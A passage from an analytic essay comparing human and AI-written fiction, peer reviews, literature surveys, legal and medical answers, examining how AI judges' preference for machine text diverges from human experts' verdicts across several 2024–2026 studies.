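Tutone and colleagues call the judge strongly biased. The averages alone do not quite establish that, because people's marks favored the same side as the judge's on ten of the 11 qualities. Averaged over all 11, people put the AI stories ahead by 0.14 points and the judge by 0.40. The human figures are also imprecise. The gap in people's creativity marks has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, so the AI stories could have been slightly better on that quality.

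The judge's ranking of the human stories is stronger evidence against it. Tutone and colleagues compared this ranking with people's using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *τ* was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11. Each story had only about two human ratings, which limits how high these figures could go. If two readers' marks for the same story had a correlation of 0.2, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average mark across all readers would reach a *τ* of only about 0.4. By that standard, the judge was a fair guide to how detailed a story was but no guide to whether readers would find it surprising.

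The judge's marks for creativity also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's creativity marks correlated mostly with their marks for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's correlated most closely with its marks for elaboration and had no relation to its marks for surprise. The judge also tended to give higher originality marks to stories with lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable to it. People slightly favoured predictable stories too, but rating predictable wording as original is a particular problem when judging fiction.

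Llama 3.3 is older than the models whose stories it judged, and a newer judge might do better. Nearly all the readers were Italian, and those who read the human stories in Italian read translations by Gemini 3 Pro. The prose in these translations was partly machine-made, which may have narrowed the gap those readers perceived between the human and AI stories.

The study tests the judge, and its human authors were users of an amateur forum, so even a perfect judge's verdict would not apply to professional writers. Testing a claim about experts requires human work written by experts, and preferably some expert readers too.

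### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Several have since won major fellowships or book contracts. For each passage, a writer imitated one of 50 admired authors, such as Alice Munro or Kazuo Ishiguro. The writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a further passage, and then wrote that passage in 200 to 450 words. Writers were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and samples.

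In a second round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on books by 30 of the authors, all living. They bought the e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate version of the model for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's own words. They kept the passage that each model would later imitate out of its training data, and checked that the imitation did not copy the original.

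The same 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people recruited online. The judges were not told which passages came from AI. Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair, and the majority decided. To judge style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

| AI system and question | Experts chose the AI text | Lay readers chose the AI text |
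|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, writing quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, closeness to the author's style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The claim that AI writing surpasses that of trained writers can be true, in the sense that trained writers themselves prefer it. It was true of one model after extra training, but not of that model or the others as most people use them. A report that "AI" writes better than experts is incomplete unless it specifies the system and the readers, because the result depends on both.

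An AI judge that prefers machine text could easily miss this reversal. If it chose the AI text every time, it would agree with the experts on 17% of the pairs from prompted models and 62% of the pairs from the fine-tuned model. A researcher who checked it only on the second set might think it an acceptable judge, even though it agreed with the experts more often there only because the writing had changed.

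The expert result after fine-tuning is less certain than the one before it. With 90 pairs, the margin of error on 62.2% is about ten points, and perhaps more, since the pairs came from only 30 authors. Majority voting may also have widened the lead, since three independent experts who each chose the AI text 58% of the time would produce a majority for it 62% of the time. The second round also used one model and fewer authors than the first, though that seems unlikely to explain a shift of 45 points. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a preregistered study, also compared MFA-trained writers with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The two studies share two researchers, so no independent team has yet confirmed either result.

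How far the result applies to expert writers depends on premise (2), that the human work was a fair sample. The writers were 25 to 35 years old and were imitating someone else. One of them said in a later interview that they had seen the task partly as paid work under time limits. Fine-tuning prepares a model for exactly this exercise, and the fine-tuned models were trained on an author's whole output, on average 583 times as much text as the prompted models received. Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not compare the AI passages with the authors' own, because judges might have recognised those or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that the models beat gifted apprentices at imitating Ishiguro, but not how they would compare with Ishiguro himself. A 450-word passage also cannot show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

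The models date from 2024. Newer ones may win over expert readers without fine-tuning, so the 17.3% figure can't be generalized to all AI writing.

### Whether the experts were responding to the text

Experts agreed with each other fairly well about quality, with a *κ* between 0.41 and 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lay readers' *κ* was between 0.07 and 0.22. When five people hardly agree, their majority verdicts over many pairs will often split almost evenly, so the lay readers' 56% for the prompted models may be little more than noise. With 150 pairs, it is within the margin of error of 50%.

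The experts' written reasons also matched in detail. Two experts who compared two imitations of the French memoirist Annie Ernaux separately objected that one over-explained the narrator's discomfort among rich people. Both preferred the other, in which the narrator just remarks that she didn't know what yogurt was. Lay readers more often praised a passage because it flowed or was easy to follow. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had "unbearably long" sentences, although Wallace was famous for writing long sentences.

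The experts praised some of the AI writing. One admired the rhythm of a sentence beginning "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking" in the fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson. The expert didn't know who had written it, so the praise is good evidence that the sentence works on a trained reader.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks later and told them which of the passages they had preferred were AI-generated. One worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Labels affect people's judgments, so such second thoughts are poor evidence about the quality of the text. But the worry may still be justified, because a quick comparison of two short passages could favour smooth writing. Asking the experts to reread the pairs after a month, still without knowing who wrote them, would show whether their preference lasts.

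### Phrase by phrase

Experts can also mark individual phrases, which shows more about where machine prose succeeds or fails than a single verdict on a whole passage does. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words closely. Half came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and language models had written the rest from summaries of those passages. The writers judged whether each highlighted phrase made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was fresh, and a phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

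Most of the machine passages came from OLMo, a family of open models, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five each. The odds that a phrase was creative were about half as high for either of these two models as for the human writers. If one human phrase in ten were creative, for example, about one in 19 of the models' phrases would be. The estimate is rough because there were so few passages, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. But the estimate was almost the same for an OLMo model with only seven billion parameters, so on this measure there is no sign that the far more capable models had caught up with the human writers.

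GPT-5 described someone praying in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The writers thought this unusual phrase did not fit the context. Human authors also had failures, including one that a writer called a misadventure of poor word choice.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked AI models to find the phrases that the writers had marked. The leading models did much better than chance, and when the researchers applied an AI judge to a different collection of texts, its novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences reasonably well. This supports premise (3) and counts against dismissing AI judges of fiction altogether. The models had the most trouble recognising phrases that did not fit their context. A judge with that weakness would give GPT-5 credit for the embarrassed chairs and miss the objection to them, so it would score a story full of such phrases too highly.

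### Ordinary readers

Someone might defend an AI judge as a guide to what ordinary readers like, even if trained writers disagree. Several experiments have found that ordinary readers prefer machine writing. In 2024, Porter and Machery reported that people without expertise in poetry rated AI poems above those of well-known poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. These readers could tell whether a poem was by AI or a human only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In an essay replying to the study, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called ChatGPT's poetry incompetent and banal. The literary experts who compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron had been similarly unimpressed by GPT-4's fiction.

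A larger experiment with stories drew wide press coverage in August 2026. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave 1,682 adults one story each, drawn from three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told some readers that a person had written the story and others that an AI had, sometimes falsely. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

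Readers could not reliably recognise human authors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives their accuracy as between 40% and 52%, and reports that familiarity with fiction did not help. Holloway's account in *News Summary*, written for self-publishing authors, reports that people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did better than chance. If that is right, people who know what to look for can recognise AI writing, but familiarity with fiction doesn't teach them what to look for.

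The study is less conclusive than its number of readers suggests, because it used only six stories. If the stories differed in quality but authorship made no difference, the three AI stories would still take the top three places one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three stories from six. The experiment is good evidence about those six stories and about the effect of the label, which Sears and Weisberg could vary independently of the text. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's fiction and human fiction in general.

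The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a smaller test with stronger human writers. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, he posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by an AI, and invited readers to rate them and guess which were which. They preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them. The readers chose to take part, and that length may suit an AI better than a novelist used to longer work.

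Other lay readers have preferred human work. In an experiment by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 380 people found ChatGPT's stories less absorbing than stories by students, though no less novel or entertaining. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) also describes ChatGPT's stories as logical and coherent but less engaging than human ones. These experiments used different models, stories and questions, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

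Ordinary readers' preference for machine fiction is sometimes strong, sometimes absent and sometimes reversed, which makes it difficult to defend AI judges as representatives of the public. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, most of the readers were ordinary readers, and they saw little difference between the two sets of stories, while the AI judge rated the machine's stories better on every quality. An AI judge could still help predict popular taste, but only if its preference weakened or reversed where readers' preference does.

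### Evidence that needs no judge

Since people and AI judges can both be biased, some researchers have looked for measures that a computer can take from the text itself. One is the Creativity Index, which treats writing as creative if its phrases do not appear elsewhere:

CI = *U*<sub>5</sub> + *U*<sub>6</sub> + … + *U*<sub>12</sub>

Here *U*<sub>L</sub> is the share of a text's words that aren't part of any sequence of *L* or more words found in a huge collection of web pages. A text copied whole from the web scores 0, and one whose five-word sequences are all new scores 8. The index can't be biased towards a machine's style, as an AI judge can, but it doesn't measure what readers mean by creativity. When Tutone and colleagues computed it for their stories, its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07.

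The results of Saakyan and colleagues, who used a related measure of how rare a phrase's wording is, explain why. Writers were more likely to call a phrase creative if its wording was rare, but rare wording can also be nonsense, and they rejected about 91% of the phrases in the rarest quarter. A quarter of the phrases that at least one writer found creative had wording more common than average. One example is "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", whose effect comes from its place in the story, which a count of word sequences cannot measure.

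Reading time seems more promising because it concerns a text's effect on readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human and machine texts by how long a statistical model predicts people would take to read each word. The machine texts used longer and rarer words and a more varied vocabulary, and their predicted time per word was higher. Yet their average surprisal was 6.51% lower. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word in its context, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal. If a human text had a perplexity of 20, a 6.51% fall in average surprisal would lower it to about 16.5.

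Machine prose can therefore be easy for a language model to predict but slow for a person to read. A phrase such as "a multifaceted endeavour" may be predictable even though both words are long and uncommon. An AI judge that rewards low perplexity would favour the phrase, while a human reader would have to work harder to read it. This would be useful independent evidence that an AI judge can prefer text that is harder for people to read. But the study predicted reading times and did not measure them, so an eye-tracking experiment would be a better test. The lay readers who compared imitations for Chakrabarty and Dhillon often praised a passage for being easy to follow, and word-by-word predictions would not capture some of what they meant, such as a clear order of events.

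Prose that takes longer to read also isn't necessarily worse. The work of William Faulkner, one of the 50 authors in that experiment, would score badly on any test of reading speed. Someone still has to judge whether the writing was worth the extra effort.

Sales also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a panel. Holloway describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. But buyers mostly choose a book before reading it, and people who generate books cheaply may also spend less on covers and advertising. Online platforms that record how far each reader gets could test the prose more directly by comparing how many people finish AI and human novels when readers don't know which kind they are reading.

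## Peer reviews, literature surveys and legal answers judged by experts

In 2026, two groups of researchers published tests comparing AI and human work, one on peer reviews and the other on literature surveys. Each test used both an AI judge and human experts. Both AI judges rated the AI work far above the human work. The experts agreed about the peer reviews but preferred the human surveys by a wide margin. One might expect AI judges to be more reliable here than on short stories, because reviews and surveys contain more checkable statements.

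### Paid reviewers against Claude

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. The service asks for at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and reviewers know that good work may lead to another paid review. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. Premise (2), that the human work is a fair sample of expert work, is therefore better supported here than in most such comparisons.

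Any recent collection of human reviews may include some written by AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) mentions an AI detector that classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. King and Worthington believe that people wrote the reviews in their collection, because many predate ChatGPT and neither the style nor the quality changed between 2019 and 2026.

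Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers, with no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, and it averaged 12.4 searches per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and did not include the judge's rubric in it.

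The AI judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It first decided from the manuscript which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if the judge preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

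Claude's review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the human review won none. In the other two, the judge's choice changed with the order of the reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it hardly affects the result.

Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly selected pairs, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI. If the 30 judgments are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 95%. But Dolan's description suggests that all three editors read the same ten pairs. In the worst case, the 30 judgments would be equivalent to only ten independent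 ones, and the interval would run from about 56% to 97%. The evidence that the editors preferred the AI reviews is therefore fairly strong, but the size of that preference is uncertain.

The editors sometimes preferred a human review, so their verdicts support the claim that Claude's reviews are usually better than those of a well-paid, conscientious expert. The title's phrase "at their best" can be read as the stronger claim that AI now beats the best experts. Only the AI judge's verdicts support that claim, because it never preferred a human review.

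### Researchers against AI surveys

A literature survey organises the research on a topic and points to what is missing. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written surveys with human-written ones, using topics from surveys of AI research with more than 50 citations each. They recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers and matched them to topics in their own areas. The researchers read two unlabelled drafts side by side and could look up the papers each draft cited. They then judged which was better on coverage, support for its claims, structure, suggestions for further research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. They could also call a tie or reject both.

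On overall usefulness, AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. Zhao and colleagues also converted the researchers' choices among all the writers, human and AI, into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the human drafts lead an AI system by *d* points, the system's chance of winning a comparison is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

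A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall rating of the AI systems. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, then answered the same five questions about a sample of 500 pairs.

| Question | Experts: human drafts | Experts: GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's chance of winning, from the experts' ratings | AI judge: human drafts | AI judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1787 | 1633 | 29% | 378 | 2439 |
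| Support for claims | 1566 | 1537 | 46% | 321 | 2470 |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 | 26% | 317 | 2485 |
| Research suggestions | 1522 | 1273 | 19% | 407 | 2367 |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 | 22% | 310 | 2490 |

The experts thought GPT-5.2 supported its claims almost as well as the human writers did, but was much worse at suggesting what to study next. The AI judge put GPT-5.2 about 2,000 points ahead on every question. Its scores reversed the experts' overall ranking and didn't show the difference between what the model did well and what it did badly.

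### Both studies in the log-odds model

The two disagreements between experts and AI judges look quite different in the model *β*(*q* + *b*), where *β* is a judge's consistency, *q* is the quality gap and *b* is the judge's preference for machine text.

| AI work and human work | Judge | AI work preferred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8's peer reviews and paid experts' | Three editors | 87% | 1.9 |
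| Claude Opus 4.8's peer reviews and paid experts' | GPT-5.5 | 100% of decided pairs | At least 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2's surveys and human drafts | Matched researchers | 22% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2's surveys and human drafts | Qwen3-235B | Over 99.9% | 12.5 |

The last two rows come from the overall Elo ratings. A perfect record has no finite log-odds, so the figure for GPT-5.5 is a lower limit. The model had no losses in 132 independent pairs, so we can be 95% confident that the human review's true chance of winning is below about 2.3%, which puts the log-odds above 3.8.

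For the peer reviews, both figures are positive. GPT-5.5 would produce this result if it were unbiased and at least twice as consistent as the editors, or if it were exactly as consistent as the editors and had a *b* of at least 1.9. We can't tell from the verdicts which explanation is right, but in either case, if the editors were unbiased themselves, they found the AI reviews better.

Neither greater consistency nor a mix of narrow wins and heavy losses for the AI drafts can explain the reversal for the surveys. An unbiased judge would choose the AI draft almost every time only if that draft were better almost every time, and then the experts should have chosen it at least half the time.

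The ratings of the AI systems alone give a rough estimate of *b*, assuming that the judge's preference for machine text favours all nine systems equally and so cancels out among them. The experts' overall ratings of these systems span 1,049 points from best to worst and the judge's span 2,325, so the judge's scale is about 2.2 times as wide. The experts put human drafts 220 points above GPT-5.2. An unbiased judge using the wider scale would have put them about 490 points above it, at roughly 2,980, but Qwen3-235B put them at 310. The shortfall is nearly 2,700 points on the judge's scale, or about 1,200 on the experts'. The judge's bias against human drafts was therefore larger than the gap the experts saw between the best and worst AI systems. The estimate is imprecise because extreme ratings depend on a few upsets, but only a very large error could account for the whole bias.

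The same judge ranked the AI systems much as the experts did. Spearman's *ρ*, like Kendall's *τ*, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the nine AI systems, the published overall ratings of the judge and the experts give a *ρ* of 0.97. Including the human drafts, which the experts ranked first and the judge eighth of ten, lowers it to 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report a still lower figure of 0.467. A researcher who tested Qwen3-235B only on AI-written surveys would have found that it ranked them almost exactly as experts did, and could then have used it to claim that AI had surpassed human authors.

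Newer judges came closer to the experts' ranking. Without examples of expert judgments, GPT-5.4 had a *ρ* of 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.809. However, a judge that ranked all nine AI systems in the same order as the experts did but put the human drafts sixth would have a *ρ* of 0.818. A judge can therefore correlate highly with experts across mostly AI-written work and still misplace the human drafts, which is the error that matters for a claim of superiority. Zhao and colleagues also raised the correlations by giving judges examples of expert verdicts.

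Disagreement among the experts does not explain well why the AI judge differed from them. Pairs of experts agreed about overall usefulness 86% of the time, while Qwen3-235B and another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other 75% of the time. The experts did agree less often than the AI judges on structure (64% against 75%) and research suggestions (56% against 74%), although the paper's text suggests the opposite. So the experts often disagreed about what made a survey better but were fairly consistent about which one they would use.

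### What the checks on the peer reviews rule out

AI judges can favour machine-written text, so King and Worthington, citing Laurito and colleagues, tested for this bias. They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and compared them with Claude's again. If style alone explained the AI's lead, the rewritten human reviews should have won about half the time. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in that test and in a comparison limited to reviews of similar length.

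These results are strong evidence that style and length are not the whole explanation. But rewriting leaves a review's content unchanged, so GPT-5.5 may still have favoured criticisms it would have made itself over a human reviewer's more unusual points.

Another weakness of the judge's first overall ranking was that King and Worthington gave the judge only the two reviews, and a reader without the manuscript can't tell a sharp criticism from a confident misreading. According to Dolan, they later repeated the comparison with the manuscript in the prompt. The judge chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never chose the human review in both presentation orders.

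EconoTimes reports that the editors had not read the manuscripts either. They could recognise a clear, specific and constructive review, and their experience of what helps authors is valuable. But they could not easily tell whether an objection to a regression was right. On that point, their verdict is weaker confirmation of the AI judge's than one might infer from the figure of 26 out of 30, because both could have mistaken a plausible error for a sound objection.

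The claim check fills part of this gap. It compared statements from the reviews with the manuscripts and marked a statement as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. EconoTimes reports 57 errors in 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human ones (15.9%). The AI reviews came from the matched condition, so they did not benefit from web searches. The 1,039 assessments covered only 959 distinct claims, probably because ten manuscripts had two human reviews and the AI's review of each was counted twice. That works out at between seven and eight claims per review for both the AI and the humans, so the AI's lower error rate was not due to making fewer claims.

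EconoTimes does not identify who or what did the checking. The error rates are human evidence for the AI reviews only if people did it. If a language model did, they are another AI verdict, though on a question with a much firmer answer than which review is better. An AI checker could still be biased. For example, it might misread a passage the same way an AI reviewer did and accept the mistake. Several specialists could recheck a random sample of the claims without knowing which review each came from.

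Even a perfect claim check would measure only part of a review's quality. Statements that the checker could not verify counted toward the total but not as errors, so a reviewer risked little by giving vague advice. A specialist who said that a method had failed in similar studies might also have been right, even if the manuscript could not confirm it. A claim check also cannot detect faults that a reviewer never mentions, and one of these may be the most important in the paper.

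*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections from other researchers. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, though King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative work. A language model produced the seven areas of comparison, and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. The editors also seem not to have specialized in the manuscripts' subjects. The objection about the areas affects the area-by-area results more than the overall ranking. The objection about the editors is more serious because the editors provide the main human support for the claim. Erz still considers the research careful and accepts that language models review papers very well.

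King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice wrote better papers. King directs the Harvard institute that developed rapidPeer. EconoTimes reports that he and Worthington disclosed their role in the service and noted that the findings did not favour it.

### Criticisms rated one at a time

Experts in a paper's subject can judge a review more closely by rating each of its criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest from public versions of the manuscripts that predated review.

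The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .009). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the best human reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

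The comparison disadvantaged the AI reviewers in one respect. For each paper, it used the highest-rated of up to three human reviewers, chosen after the ratings were known, which selects for luck as well as skill.

In other ways the comparison favoured the AI reviewers. The researchers told each model to make at most five criticisms, and the models averaged 4.2, while human reviews contained 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the most important problems will have a higher average score than one who adds a few minor ones, even if the longer review is more useful. If the composite score is roughly the share of criticisms that are good, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per review, while a human review of average length with a score of 48.2% contained about 4.2. The AI reviewers also set out each criticism as a claim followed by quoted evidence, which suits a rating scale that rewards evidence.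 Journals had not asked their reviewers for that format.

The advantage shrinks for whole reviews. According to *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the web page of a reviewing service built from the study, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best of several human specialists on 48.6% of papers. That is still an impressive result, but the best human was ahead on slightly more than half.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers raised similar points. The overlap was 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human ones. This supports the suspicion that an AI judge may find its own objections in another model's review. Paired comparisons also don't measure how varied a set of reviews is. Even if an AI review were better than each of three human reviews, a journal that replaced all three with AI reviews could miss more problems. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar counterpart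 in the human reviews, so adding an AI reviewer would give authors new criticisms.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most damaging were that the AI reviewers had a poor knowledge of methods in particular subfields, lost track of material across long papers and their supplements, and exaggerated minor issues. A former editor without the manuscript would struggle to notice the first two. Kim, Yoon and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers should complement human ones, not replace them. They tested models older than Claude Opus 4.8, so some of these weaknesses may have since diminished.

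The case for AI reviewers is probably strongest on technical errors. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the organisers added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors. The labels make this result more persuasive, because people often mark work down when they know an AI produced it.

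Turner separates this kind of help from advising editors on what to publish, which is another job of peer review. A reviewer can be right about every error in a manuscript without knowing whether the paper is important enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington did not test judgments of importance, which are closer to a matter of taste.

### Law professors and their colleagues

In a Stanford study, human experts preferred AI answers to legal questions over answers written by law professors. According to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026), 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from a language model. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (log-odds of 1.1). The professors also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or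 harmful far less often than the human ones, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

These professors knew the subject, so they could more easily notice a wrong answer than editors who had not read the manuscripts. They also preferred the AI answers despite any loyalty they felt towards their profession. If an AI judge had given the same verdict, critics could have blamed a bias towards AI-written text. Fluent writing may have influenced the professors too, but the lower rate of harmful or misleading answers is harder to explain by style.

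The number of comparisons makes the 75% look more precise than it is. Three thousand independent comparisons would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, but these covered only 40 questions. If comparisons on the same question tended to go the same way, the margin could be as large as 13 points, which would still leave the AI clearly ahead. The result covers one area of law and compares the AI with a typical professor rather than the best one.

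A student choosing between an AI tutor and an unknown professor would have good reason to consider the AI's answer to a contract law question. But comparing written answers to set questions doesn't test other skills that a client with a dispute needs from a lawyer, such as knowing which facts to ask about.

### Why the experts split

Experts preferred AI peer reviews but human literature surveys. The AI judges didn't cause this difference, since the experts reached their verdicts without them. A better AI judge might have detected that the AI surveys were worse, but the experts would still have preferred the human ones.

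Progress in AI probably explains some of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the AI systems in the main survey comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was also tested in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, where it was competitive with the best human reviewer of each paper. On surveys, the experts' ratings gave the same model only a 22% chance of beating a human draft. The two studies used different experts and measures, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that newer models explain only part of the difference.

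The nature of the work seems to matter more. A peer reviewer starts with a finished manuscript and looks for faults, and each good objection stands on its own. A survey writer has to find the relevant papers, decide how they fit together, and leave most of them out. Zhao and colleagues observed that the AI drafts often resembled efficient bibliographies. A small pilot in biology produced the same ranking, with human drafts well ahead of the AI drafts and the largest gaps again in structure and research suggestions.

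The gap was smaller when the AI had better tools for the task. Zhao and colleagues also used some of the topics to test Open Deep Research, a system that plans and searches before it writes. Its rating was 80 points below that of the human drafts, which implies that it would win about 39% of comparisons with them.

The human work also differed. RapidPeer's reviewers were well paid, but each spent only a few hours writing a few pages about someone else's manuscript. A good survey can take a team of researchers months, which makes it harder to beat. If the human drafts in LitReview Arena came from the well-cited surveys that supplied the topics, the AI drafts were compared with some of the most successful writing in the field, and some of the experts may have recognised it.

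The experts also had different information and instructions. Those who judged surveys knew the topic and could follow the citations, while the editors compared reviews of manuscripts they had not seen. Zhao and colleagues warned their experts not to be swayed by fluent prose, long lists of citations or generic suggestions for future work. The advice is sensible, but these faults are common in machine writing, so the warnings may have made the experts harder on AI drafts. If the surveys were equal in quality, the experts would need a bias against machine text of about 1.3 units to produce GPT-5.2's 22%. Even then, the lead Qwen3-235B gave GPT-5.2 would be far too large.

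Evaluations of AI peer reviews leave out manuscript authors, who know their work better than any editor does and can see which comments lead to a better paper. RapidPeer could send each author one human and one AI review in a common format, without saying which is which. After the author has revised the paper, it could ask which review was more useful. Authors asked before they have tried to act on the advice might prefer the kinder review.

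## Medical answers graded by AI and by physicians

Readers can check some parts of a medical answer, such as the diagnosis or the dose, against a test result or a guideline, but not its tone, length or order. For example, a woman with type 2 diabetes might write that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. A good answer must describe the signs of low blood sugar correctly, but two good doctors could disagree about whether to begin with those signs or with her fear of needles.

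Experts can disagree even about the checkable parts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. Premise (1), that there is a standard beyond the judge's liking, is still easier to accept in medicine than in fiction, because patients get better or worse whatever anyone thinks of the advice. But measuring patients' health is slow and expensive, and most comparisons of AI with physicians grade the answers instead.

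### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known of these tests is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and the rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in total. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, grades whether the answer meets each criterion but is not given the criterion's point value. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

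Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, uses the insulin question as a worked example.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why the patient needs insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

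An answer that meets the first four criteria and avoids the last two earns all 22 points. A doctor might think the woman will take in very little until she is less afraid, and so write only about needles and about settling the dose together. That answer earns 10 points, or 45%. An answer that covers everything and also invents a clinical detail earns 14, or 64%. Some readers would prefer the short, honest answer, but it scores lower because the rubric's points were set in advance.

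According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as noticing that the patient has left something out. The remaining criteria concern communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). A HealthBench score therefore mostly reflects whether an answer is correct and whether it covers what the physicians listed.

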